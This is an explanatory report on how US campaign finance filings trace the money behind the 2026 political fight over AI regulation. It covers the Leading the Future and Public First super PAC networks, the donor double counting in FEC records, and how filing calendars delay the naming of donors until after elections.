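# Campaign finance disclosure and who funds the US political fight over AI regulation

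## The money behind the AI regulation fight and the filings that track it

US campaign finance disclosure laws require political groups to report where their money comes from and where it goes. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), a six-member agency, publishes most of these reports but has lacked the quorum it needs to enforce the disclosure rules. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 congressional elections, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a study by the Campaign Legal Center, which advocates tighter campaign finance law. The donors disagree about who should regulate AI and how strictly. One camp wants a single federal standard that overrides, or "preempts", state AI laws. Two attempts in Congress to limit state laws failed in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them, the news outlet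 NOTUS reported. In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The other camp wants stronger state and federal safeguards, and objects to overriding state laws before Congress has passed adequate rules of its own. One safety group complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

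The two camps' positions overlap. The industry-backed side campaigns for a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS calls a euphemism for blocking states from enforcing AI laws. But the pro-safeguards side opened its advertising in Tennessee by praising a Republican senator's bill that would also create a national framework, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that three Democrats whom the industry-backed side endorsed in May had all said that AI needs regulation. The camps seem to disagree mainly about how much protection a federal law must contain before it overrides state laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections, with a federal standard now possible.

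Two networks of political groups dominate the spending. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), opened in August 2025 and favors light federal rules. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, called it a "counterforce" to those who would build a patchwork of regulation. It funds two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones, and has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) traced $125 million of Leading the Future's funding to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

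The Public First network supports stronger AI safeguards. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded the nonprofit at the top, Public First Action. Three super PACs sit below it: Public First, which is bipartisan, Jobs and Democracy for Democratic races, and Defending Our Values for Republican ones. The nonprofit announced in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). According to Koltai, the AI company Anthropic has given $40 million, so its donations account for at most half of that total.

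Someone who follows this money may want to know who gave it, which firms were paid with it, or what policies the giver wants. A filing that shows one of these can be useless for finding another.

### Super PACs and the legal terms

Federal law limits direct gifts to candidates. For the 2025–2026 elections, an ordinary political action committee (PAC) may give a candidate $5,000 per election, or $3,500 if it has not qualified as a "multicandidate" committee, and a corporation may give nothing from its own funds, according to the FEC's *Corporate PAC Operations, Part 2* (2025). In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not cap spending made without the candidate's involvement. It reasoned that an ad made without prearrangement is worth less to the candidate and less likely to be part of a corrupt bargain. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (January 2010), the Court let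 corporations and unions spend their own treasury money in the same way. Later that year, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that if independent spending carries no risk of corruption, the government has no anticorruption reason to limit gifts to a group that does nothing else. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) traces the super PAC to that ruling.

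An ordinary PAC may take up to $5,000 a year from one person. A super PAC may take any amount from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, but nothing from foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks or federally chartered corporations, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. A super PAC may not give to candidates or parties, and it must report its donors, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains. A group must register as a political committee once it raises or spends just $1,000 on federal elections, but courts have limited this requirement to groups whose major purpose is electing or defeating candidates.

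Super PACs spend mostly on independent expenditures. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines these as messages that expressly urge the election or defeat of an identifiable federal candidate and are not made in cooperation with a candidate or party, or at their suggestion. "Smith for Congress" counts as express, and so does a message without such words if a reasonable viewer could take it only as a call to elect or defeat someone, whatever the sponsor intended. Independent expenditures are not limited, but if the sponsor worked with the campaign, the ad counts as a contribution and contribution limits apply. Sharing a consultant can be enough if the firm served the campaign in the previous 120 days and passes on information about the campaign's plans that matters to the ad.

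Issue ads stop short of express advocacy, but they can name a candidate, attack her record on AI and ask viewers to call her office. Some of these ads must be reported to the FEC, although NOTUS describes the nonprofits that run them as owing only an annual tax return. An ad counts as an electioneering communication if it names a federal candidate, runs on broadcast, cable or satellite within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election (from September 4 in 2026), and can reach 50,000 people in the district or state. According to the FEC's *Making electioneering communications*, a sponsor that spends more than $10,000 a year on these ads must report them on Form 9. The same ad shown as an online video is not an electioneering communication, whenever it runs.

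The nonprofits in both networks are "social welfare" organizations, tax-exempt under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. The IRS lets such a group make lobbying its primary activity and also do election work, as long as election work is not its primary activity. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025) gives the same test. In return for limiting its election work, the group gets a good deal of privacy.

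### Five steps from donor to message

Political money can pass from a donor to an intermediary, then to a group that spends it, then to a vendor the group hires, and finally to an advertisement or lobbyist. A different filing covers each part of this path.

| Step | Filing, and who files it | When | What it lists | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | Form 3X, by super PACs to the FEC | Quarterly or monthly, with extra reports around elections | Donors, total receipts, total spending | The people behind a donor that is itself a group |
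| Intermediary | Form 990 with Schedule B, by nonprofits to the IRS | Four and a half months after the group's year ends, or six months later on request | Revenue, and the size of each large gift | Contributors' names |
| Spending group | 24- and 48-hour notices, by committees (Schedule E) and other spenders (Form 5) | Within a day or two of the ad's release | Payee, date, amount, purpose, candidate | A committee's donors, who appear in its next Form 3X |
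| Spending group | Form 9, by sponsors of electioneering communications | Within 24 hours of airing | Ad costs, vendors, candidates, some donors | Donors who gave for general purposes |
| Vendor | The payee lines of the FEC reports above | As above | The company that the group paid | Firms further down the chain |
| Message | "Paid for by" notice on the ad | While the ad runs | The sponsor's name and a contact | The sponsor's funders |
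| Lobbyist | LD-2, by lobbying firms and by organizations with their own lobbyists, to Congress | 20 days after each quarter | Issues, bill numbers, lobbyists, rounded totals | The client's position on a bill |
| State races | Campaign reports, by state committees to state agencies | Varies by state | Varies by state | Varies by state |

Ordinarily, a super PAC reports the gifts it receives and its donors file nothing. This works fairly well for Leading the Future. For example, Think Big ran an ad for Ben McAdams, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Utah. Think Big's reports list Leading the Future as a donor, and Leading the Future's reports list Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, so a reader can trace the ad to the original source (the person or company whose own income first supplied the money) with two documents. Leading the Future's transfers to its affiliated super PACs also add up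 across filings. NOTUS found $5 million to each in late 2025, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported another $5 million each in the first quarter of 2026, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported $10 million each in the second quarter. The total matches the $20 million apiece that Koltai reported just before the election.

The same exercise fails for Public First. Jobs and Democracy's FEC reports show $15.4 million from Public First Action, but not who gave that money to Public First Action. The nonprofit must also file a Form 990. According to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*, a group on calendar-year books must file by May 15 of the following year, with an automatic six-month extension on request, so money from 2026 might not show up until November 2027. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)*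 (2024), a 501(c)(4) lists the amount of each contribution of $5,000 or more but enters "N/A" in place of the contributor's name. The group keeps the names in its own books and shows them to the IRS if asked. The public knows about Anthropic's first $20 million because the company reported the gift itself, as The Texas Tribune noted.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* argues that donor privacy is easier to defend for a group that holds events and runs polls than for one that funds super PACs. That seems right, and because the argument concerns a group's structure, it applies to either side. Build American AI has the same right to keep its donors' names private. So does Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that is backed by White House adviser David Sacks and planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda.

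Spending groups must report large independent expenditures quickly. Under the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee must file within 48 hours when its independent expenditures in a race reach $10,000, and within 24 hours when they reach $1,000 with fewer than 20 days left before the election. The deadline is counted from when the ad reaches the public, and the duty to file these notices ends 24 hours before election day. Groups that are not committees face the same thresholds and use Form 5, according to the FEC's guides to *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers* and *24-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*. They also owe a quarterly report once their total passes $250, according to the compliance firm MultiState. Donors are disclosed more slowly. The *FEC Form 3X* (2026) from MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, covers October 15 to November 23 and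 has a filing date of December 3, a month after the vote.

Form 9 is also filed quickly, with a 24-hour deadline according to the FEC's *Electioneering communications periods*. According to an FEC page archived in 2012, *Electioneering Communications*, the sponsor must name everyone who gave it $1,000 or more since the start of the previous year. The law firm Wiley, in *Federal Electioneering Communication Rules Apply Starting September 6*, describes a narrower duty to name those who gave for the purpose of furthering the ads. On that reading, the form leaves out donors who gave for general support.

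The rapid notices are detailed enough to map the spending race by race, as Sledge (2026) did with FEC records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which relays the results, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million was spent for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state AI bill and lost his primary in June. The notices show less about vendors. They name the company that the committee paid, so they don't show who made an ad when the payment goes through an intermediary. By Bot Mutiny's account, Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group alleges breaks the FEC's disclosure rules.

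Federal committees can also send money to state ones. Leading the Future sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee, in the first quarter, Axios reported. It has funded a PAC that supports Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The federal report shows such a transfer, but state filings cover how the recipient spends the money.

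Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a lobbying firm must register for a client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter, and an organization with in-house lobbyists must register once its lobbying costs exceed $16,000 a quarter. A person counts as a lobbyist for a client after making more than one contact with a covered official, if lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of the time they spend on that client over three months. Filers round totals of $5,000 or more to the nearest $10,000. One permitted accounting method excludes the cost of placing ads that urge citizens to contact Congress.

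No disclosure form requires funders to state their aims. The lobbying report comes closest because it must describe specific issues as well as cite bill numbers, but a company can file the same description whether it lobbies for or against a preemption bill. The ads also reveal little about funders' aims. Think Big praised McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Koltai found the same two-sided approach in Public First's super PACs, and none of the ads she compared mentioned AI.

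No filing can confirm what the donors and their groups say in public. Leading the Future says it wants to avoid a fragmented, state-by-state approach. Anthropic said in February that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others wrote AI policy, and that vast resources had gone to opponents of regulation. According to the tracking site Citation Needed, critics suspect that Anthropic is promoting rules that would help its own business. The Campaign Legal Center says both sides are paying for a say in how the government regulates them, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and their investors.

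## Donor names in super PAC reports

Six donors supplied the $75.9 million in outside gifts that Leading the Future and its affiliated super PACs reported through September 2026. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave about two-thirds of it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave almost all the rest.

| Name in the filing | Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
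| A16Z Capital Management, LLC | Leading the Future | August 22, 2025 | $25,000,000 |
| Perplex AI Inc. | Leading the Future | August 22, 2025 | $100,000 |
| Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | September 12, 2025 | $12,500,000 |
| Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | September 12, 2025 | $12,500,000 |
| Ronald Conway | Think Big | October 21, 2025 | $500,000 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, Inc. | American Mission | 2025 | $250,000 |
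| A16Z Capital Management, LLC | Leading the Future | February 11, 2026 | $25,000,000 |
| Total | | | $75,850,000 |

Five of these gifts went to Leading the Future, the lead super PAC. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 lists four, and a second *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), for January to March, lists the fifth. "Perplex AI Inc." is evidently Perplexity, the AI search company, which NOTUS names among the donors.

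NOTUS reported that Leading the Future named Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, among its main donors. Neither man appears in the super PAC's own reports because their money went to its affiliates. Conway gave to Think Big. The gift to American Mission came from Lonsdale Enterprises, a company that Lonsdale appears to control, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), which the group filed with the FEC in May over the affiliates' payments to vendors.

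For an individual donor, the form has spaces for an address, an employer and an occupation. Greg Brockman's entry shows his job at OpenAI but no address, and Anna Brockman's shows none of the three. The committee wrote in the blank spaces that it had requested the information under the "best efforts" rule, which protects a treasurer who asks for these details and doesn't get them. The missing details hardly matter here because reporters knew who Anna Brockman was, but it would be much harder to identify an unknown donor with a common name who gave $12.5 million.

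The large gifts seem to have stopped in February. Leading the Future began April with $51.1 million, sent $20 million to its affiliates and ended June with $31.5 million, so another large donation in that period is unlikely. It reported no new donations for July to September, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Late in the campaign, the network added a fourth super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who favor data centers. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Building the Future spent $2.5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and reported no receipts through September 30.

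### Why some totals are $50 million too high

The Campaign Legal Center's complaint puts the investors' funding of the network at more than $125 million. It lists $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million each from the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $12.5 million from each of the Brockmans and $100,000 from Perplexity. Those amounts add up to $125.1 million, but Leading the Future had reported only $75.1 million in contributions by then, $50 million less.

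The filings list the firm's money twice, once under the firm's name and once split between its founders, but count it only once in total contributions. In the 2025 report, the firm's $25 million entry carries the note "see attribution below", and two entries of $12.5 million each, labeled "partnership attribution", name Horowitz and Andreessen. If all three were separate gifts, contributions for the period would come to $75.1 million, but the report's total is $50.1 million. The first-quarter report also lists $25 million from the firm and half that amount beside each founder's name, with total contributions of $25 million.

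Leading the Future lists the money this way because of an FEC rule on limited liability companies. The rule treats a company taxed as a partnership like any other partnership, so its contributions count as coming from both the company and its partners. A committee therefore names the company and then shows each partner's share. The complaint cites the FEC's online search of individual contributions, where these entries can appear as separate rows. Someone who adds up those rows will count the same $50 million twice.

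Koltai's $125 million figure seems to contain the same error. The filings support $75 million from the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz. The Campaign Legal Center's September total of more than $180 million also combines companies' gifts with individuals', so it may be too high. The mistake inflates the amount that readers associate with a few named people, but it does not weaken the legal claim in the May complaint, which concerns whom the affiliates paid.

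Public trackers avoid this particular double count in different ways. Transformer credits each founder with $25 million and the firm with nothing. Citation Needed lists the founders' shares and also credits the firm with $50 million as a related company, but doesn't add the two together. Its $80.8 million total for the network still looks about $5 million too high. It includes $5.5 million for Think Big, but NOTUS found that $5 million of that was a transfer from Leading the Future and only Conway's $500,000 came from outside the network.

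Smaller differences between published totals come from what each one counts. Transformer's total of $75.54 million for Leading the Future through March includes $435,802 in bank interest, while the $75.1 million figure covers only contributions. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gives $50.8 million for the network in 2025, which is roughly the lead committee's contributions plus the Conway and Lonsdale gifts.

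### Announced money and reported money

The network has announced far more money than its super PACs have reported. It announced $125 million for 2025, including money for its nonprofit side, while its lead super PAC reported receipts of $50.3 million, according to NOTUS. The complaint's figure is also $125 million, but this appears to be a coincidence. In April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, Axios reported. Its super PACs had disclosed about $76 million in gifts by then, so about $64 million of the announced total does not appear in their reports.

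Some of that money may have gone to Build American AI, and some may never have arrived. The super PAC said the Brockmans originally promised $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), and the filings show half of that. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff at the end of September that he had no plans to give the other $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction".

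The announced totals may well include pledges. The figure rose from $125 million in January to a little over $140 million in April, even though Leading the Future received $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz in February. Unless the actual April total was well above that figure, the network had probably counted part of the gift before receiving it. An FEC report lists a contribution only after the committee receives it, so the filings are much better for finding out what donors paid than for estimating what a group expects to spend.

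The larger figure can still have political effects. A candidate deciding whether to support an AI bill in early 2026 would have heard that the network had $125 million or more, but she could not have learned from the filings how much of it was available to use against her. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, used WIRED's reporting to put the network's starting fund at around $100 million and its balance at the end of the campaign at just over $20 million.

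### Following an ad against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, ran for Congress as a Democrat in the state's 12th district. Think Big spent $8.2 million to defeat him, by Citation Needed's count. That was more than a fifth of the $37.6 million the whole network spent on federal races, and essentially all of its spending against any candidate. Spending against Bores had reached just over $2.4 million by the end of April, according to the complaint, so about 70 percent of it came in the last eight weeks before the June 23 primary.

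Tracing a Think Big ad, such as the one for Ben McAdams, to Greg Brockman takes three steps: from the ad to Think Big, from Think Big to Leading the Future, and from Leading the Future to Brockman. Reaching Andreessen and Horowitz takes a fourth step because their shares are listed under their firm's gift. Reaching Conway takes two steps because he gave directly to Think Big.

Disclosure worked roughly as Congress intended here. Every step has a filing, the amounts match, and the filings lead to people whose business interests are easy to look up. They show who funded the committee, but not which donor's money paid for a particular ad. Two-thirds of Leading the Future's contributions came from Andreessen Horowitz, but the committee's managers decided how to use the pooled money, so the firm did not necessarily choose to spend two-thirds of $8.2 million on beating Bores.

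Conway, a major Democratic donor, gave $500,000 to Think Big, the arm of the network that works in Democratic races. Think Big's largest single campaign turned out to be an attack on a Democrat. In October, Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said that his boss regretted ever giving money to the operation, according to Hashim and Irwin. Think Big's report records the amount and date of the gift, but has no place to record what Conway thought the money would pay for.

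The money supporting Bores is harder to trace. The Public First network spent about $15 million backing him, according to Stan's account of the election results. Sledge counted $21.3 million from both networks, which would leave about $13 million in support of Bores after subtracting Think Big's $8.2 million. By either count, Bores's supporters spent considerably more than his opponents.

Much of that support came through Jobs and Democracy. Between April and June, it received $3.3 million from the affiliated super PAC Public First and nearly $10 million from the nonprofit Public First Action, Axios reported. Public First names its donors, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. An ad for Bores is therefore three steps from Amodei, just as an ad against Bores is three steps from Brockman. But Public First provided only about a quarter of the money Jobs and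 Democracy received from its two affiliates in those months, and the rest came from the nonprofit, whose donors are unnamed.

In this race, the public can identify who funded Leading the Future's super PAC ads against Bores more fully than who funded the ads defending him. This comparison covers only the two networks' election ads, because Leading the Future also has a nonprofit with unnamed donors.

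Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat. Hashim and Irwin call the result "hardly a win" for Leading the Future because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The spending totals don't show whether the ads hurt Bores. His side was better funded and lost, but he might have lost by more without that help, or the attacks might have mattered less than Lasher's appeal.

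### Personal money and company money

The contributions from Brockman, OpenAI's president, are legally his own. OpenAI appears in the filing only as his employer and is not a donor to Leading the Future. However, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found the super PAC, according to Hashim and Irwin. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had also supported a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. A reader who sees "OpenAI" beside Brockman's name therefore has reason to wonder how far his politics differ from the company's, which the filing does not show.

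*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe the pressure OpenAI staff put on Brockman before he dropped the second $25 million. Employees had no vote on how he spent his money, but they could object to what the donation implied about their workplace.

A search of FEC records for donors employed by OpenAI finds people on both sides of the fight over AI regulation. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together contributed more than $2 million to the Public First super PAC between April and June, according to Axios. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI workers' political giving aligned with that of Anthropic, their direct competitor. Adding up all gifts from OpenAI employees and calling the total "OpenAI money", as tallies by employer often do, would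 hide this disagreement and treat one very rich executive's gifts as representative of everyone who works there.

Andreessen Horowitz's donations came from the firm's management company, but the attribution lines make them easy to read as personal gifts from its founders. NOTUS described the founders as having "personally" given $12.5 million each in 2025. When Leading the Future launched, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the firm aimed to use the super PAC to support politicians who understood the promise of AI, according to Fortune. "Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million" is a fairer description than "two investors gave $25 million each", although both are defensible under the FEC's rule.

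Anthropic and its chief executive, Amodei, gave to different parts of the same network. Amodei's $1 million went to a super PAC and appears under his name. The company gave much more to Public First Action and stipulated that the nonprofit could not use the money on elections, Sledge reported. A corporation may give directly to a super PAC, so Anthropic chose this arrangement. As a result, FEC donor records show Amodei backing Public First's election work but do not show Anthropic, even though the company publicly announced its support for the network. As with Brockman, the filing names the executive, and readers have to work out the company's role from other sources.

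In early 2026, Defending Our Values, the Public First network's Republican arm, also reported gifts of between $1,000 and $100,000 from a few employees of Anthropic and the software company Adobe, according to Axios. A donor's listed employer may reveal little about the motive for a gift. An Adobe employee, for example, could be giving because of the company's interests, a personal worry about AI or a friendship with someone at Public First.

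### Names that never mention AI

Few voters will look up any of this unless an ad prompts them to. The names Think Big, American Mission, Jobs and Democracy, and Defending Our Values give no hint of AI, and neither did the ads that Koltai compared. The committees are more open on their websites, where Think Big and American Mission each promise, in almost identical mission statements, to back candidates from their own party who have a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision."

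The ads leave out AI policy, so the donors' names may be a viewer's only practical clue that it is involved. This seems to be the best argument for donor disclosure in these races. "Paid for by Think Big" means very little until the next filing leads to a venture capital firm and the president of OpenAI.

A super PAC's donors can be a misleading clue to the positions of the candidates it supports. In the fall of 2026, the Leading the Future network spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Most people who knew who funds the network would expect its candidates to oppose strict AI laws.

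## Filing dates and donors named after the vote

A donor's name helps voters only if they can see it before they vote. Super PACs report contributions much more slowly than they report ad purchases, so late contributions may not become public until after the election.

### The reporting calendar

In an election year, a PAC can file its regular FEC reports quarterly or monthly. A quarterly filer reports on April 15, July 15 and October 15. According to the FEC's *Quarterly filers*, it must also file a pre-primary report if it spends on a primary between its last report and the close of books, which is 20 days before the vote. That report is due 12 days before the vote. A monthly filer reports each month's activity by the 20th of the next month and files no pre-primary reports.

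For Kentucky's May 19, 2026 primary, the pre-primary report covered activity through April 29 and was due on May 7, according to the FEC's *Congressional pre-election reporting dates (2026)*. A committee's deadline for naming a donor therefore depended on when it received the money and which filing schedule it had chosen.

| Contribution received | Deadline for a quarterly filer | Deadline for a monthly filer |
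|---|---|---|
| March 1–31 | April 15 | April 20 |
| April 1–29 | May 7, if the committee spent on the primary by April 29; otherwise July 15 | May 20, the day after the vote |
| April 30 | July 15 | May 20 |
| May 1–19 | July 15 | June 20 |

In Kentucky, monthly filing could hide donors for longer before the vote than quarterly filing, although it sounds more open. A monthly filer could keep every contribution from April 1 onward undisclosed until the polls had closed, a period of seven weeks. A quarterly filer that was already buying ads in April could do this only for contributions from the last 20 days. After the vote, the monthly filer has to name its May donors almost a month sooner than the quarterly filer.

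Committees can have ordinary reasons for filing monthly. The FEC tells party committees active in many primaries that they may find monthly filing easier, since each primary could otherwise require its own report. A committee may change its filing schedule once a year.

A quarterly filer can also lawfully avoid the pre-primary report by collecting money in April, waiting until April 30 to spend any of it on the race, and naming its donors in July. A report filed on time can still be too late for some voters. Kentucky opened in-person absentee voting on May 6 for people with an approved excuse, according to WEKU (2026), a day before the reports were due.

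Monthly and quarterly filers had nearly the same schedule for the general election on November 3. According to the FEC's *2026 Monthly reports*, reports covering activity through October 14 were due on October 22, and money received after October 14 did not have to be disclosed until December 3. The FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* gives the same dates, but a quarterly filer had to file the October 22 report only if it had spent on the election between October 1 and October 14.

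The 24- and 48-hour notices do not fill these gaps, because committees list contributions on a separate schedule that they file only with their regular reports. For example, a notice that Think Big (2026) filed on February 14 lists the dates, the company it paid and about $125,000 in digital advertising against Alex Bores, but the form has no space for donors. A voter could therefore learn within two days that Think Big was attacking Bores, but could find its donors only in an older report, which a new committee would not have.

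Pop-up super PACs take advantage of this by forming and raising their money so close to an election that their first report naming donors comes after the vote. An established committee can also keep its last 20 days of contributions hidden until then, but readers can usually get a good idea of who is paying from its earlier reports.

### Kentucky 4th PAC

The Kentucky race had no evident connection to AI, but its filings show which disclosure delays the law allows. Representative Thomas Massie lost the Republican primary to Ed Gallrein, whom President Trump had endorsed. Campaigns and outside groups spent $37 million, a record for a House primary, according to WKMS's *A record-shattering $37M was spent on Kentucky’s Massie-Gallrein race* (2026). Kentucky 4th PAC, the biggest outside spender on Massie's side, bought $6.7 million in ads against Gallrein.

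Kentucky 4th PAC registered on March 16 and chose to file quarterly. Its April 15 report covered activity through March 31 and showed no money raised or spent. The PAC then spent about $3.5 million between April 1 and April 29. The Campaign Legal Center argues that this spending triggered a pre-primary report due on May 7. The PAC did not file one, and the center complained to the FEC on June 1.

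The PAC filed the report two days later, two weeks after the primary. The report listed five contributions between April 1 and April 28, totaling $3,500,750, all from a nonprofit called Tamarack Aspen, Inc., according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Supplemental Complaint* (2026). If the Campaign Legal Center is right about the law, voters should have been able to see these contributions 12 days before the primary.

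The rest of the delay was lawful. Kentucky 4th PAC's June 10 report lists another $3.2 million from Tamarack Aspen, in five payments between May 4 and May 18. These all came after the books closed, so the PAC had no duty to report them before the vote. It could have waited until July 15 but filed about five weeks before that deadline. The law allowed the PAC to leave about 48 percent of Tamarack Aspen's $6.7 million undisclosed until after the primary, and the complaint concerns the other 52 percent.

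FEC regulations require a pre-election report only for spending not "previously disclosed", so the PAC might answer that its 24- and 48-hour notices had already disclosed the April spending. The Campaign Legal Center expected this defense and argued that the phrase refers to regular reports. Otherwise, almost any super PAC that filed its notices properly would escape the pre-election report. The FEC's guidance seems to support this reading. In its example, a committee needs a pre-primary report because its latest *quarterly* report did not include the spending.

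The May contributions closely match the ad purchases. Payments of $1 million and $600,000 arrived on May 4 and May 6, around the time of a $1.6 million television purchase. The PAC then spent $1.56 million on television and $40,000 on mail, and the last three payments from Tamarack Aspen total exactly $1.6 million. This looks more like a funder paying for individual ads than a donor supporting a committee's general work. Voters could not have noticed the pattern before the vote because the notices listed only the spending.

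Even if the May 7 report had been on time, voters would not have learned who supplied the money. They would have seen an unfamiliar name, Tamarack Aspen, and perhaps suspected that someone was hiding behind it. A lawyer in Ohio incorporated Tamarack Aspen in Delaware three days before the PAC registered. Its mailing address is a shipping center in Dallas, and the Campaign Legal Center found no website or other activity. The center alleges that Tamarack Aspen is a straw donor, meaning that someone else unlawfully used its name to give. The evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to see how a three-week-old nonprofit with no public activity could have started giving so much money from its own funds. In July, WKMS reported that the true source was still unknown.

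Some of the other side's funding also became public late. MAGA KY, a super PAC created by Trump campaign advisers, launched nearly $3 million in ads against Massie in the last two weeks before the vote. Another committee, America 21 PAC, paid for most of those ads, and July filings showed more clearly who its donors were. They included the hedge fund manager Paul Singer.

### Lead Left PAC and the Illinois groups

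Lead Left PAC spent more than $3 million on Democratic primaries in Nebraska, Pennsylvania and Texas in May, before it had any donors on record, according to WyoFile. Some of its ads supported Maureen Galindo, a Texas candidate whom Democratic leaders had condemned for antisemitic comments. The group's website said it was "against MAGA extremists", but Democrats accused Republicans of funding it to help weak candidates win nominations.

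Lead Left's report for May, filed on June 20, shows that all $3.19 million of its contributions came from Conservative Americans PAC. Nebraska had already voted on May 12, Pennsylvania on May 19 and Texas, in a runoff, on May 26. The donor's name alone would have given Democratic primary voters good reason to distrust the ads.

The Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* acknowledges that this timing is "not currently prohibited"; the center's complaint against Lead Left concerns payments to vendors. Filing quarterly would not have helped voters in Nebraska or Pennsylvania, because the books for those primaries closed in April and Lead Left received its first contribution on May 5. The books for the Texas runoff closed on May 6. If Lead Left had filed quarterly and had spent on the runoff by then, it would have had to report its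 first $2.69 million by May 14, 12 days before the vote.

Three pop-up super PACs in the March 17 Illinois primaries used filing dates to avoid naming their donors until after the vote: Elect Chicago Women, Affordable Chicago Now and Chicago Progressive Partnership. According to The Intercept's *Who's Spending in Your Congressional Election?*, reports filed afterward showed that the first two received money from United Democracy Project, the super PAC of the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC. Elect Chicago Women then passed $1 million to Chicago Progressive Partnership.

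A quarterly filer active in Illinois had until March 5 to report contributions received through February 25. A monthly filer could wait until March 20, three days after the vote, to report all its February contributions. Reporters had connected the three groups to AIPAC before the primary because of some shared vendors. Attentive readers could therefore strongly suspect the connection, but they didn't know the donors' names or how much they had given.

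### The AI networks on the same calendar

The delay mattered much less for the two AI networks. The Intercept found that, as of May, AI groups were dividing their spending between Democratic and Republican affiliates instead of using pop-up super PACs. Leading the Future files quarterly, and its first reports came well before most of the races it spent on.

Leading the Future received its largest delayed contribution, the second $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, on February 11 and reported it on April 15. By then Texas and North Carolina had already voted, on March 3, as had Illinois, on March 17. American Mission had spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), which cited the tracking firm AdImpact. Think Big spent $2.57 million supporting two Illinois Democrats, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, according to Transformer's *Think Big*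 (2026).

But Leading the Future had already named Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans as donors in its report for 2025, filed at the end of January. Voters in March could find out who was funding the network, though not that Andreessen Horowitz had doubled its contribution.

Leading the Future can keep a new donor unnamed until the end of the quarter because it passes money to its affiliates instead of buying ads itself. In the first quarter, it gave them $10 million and they bought the ads. Its April report starts from January 1, so it evidently filed no pre-primary report in between. The pre-primary period in Texas and North Carolina ended on February 11. If Leading the Future had bought ads in those states by that day, it would have had to name the source of the $25 million contribution by February 19.

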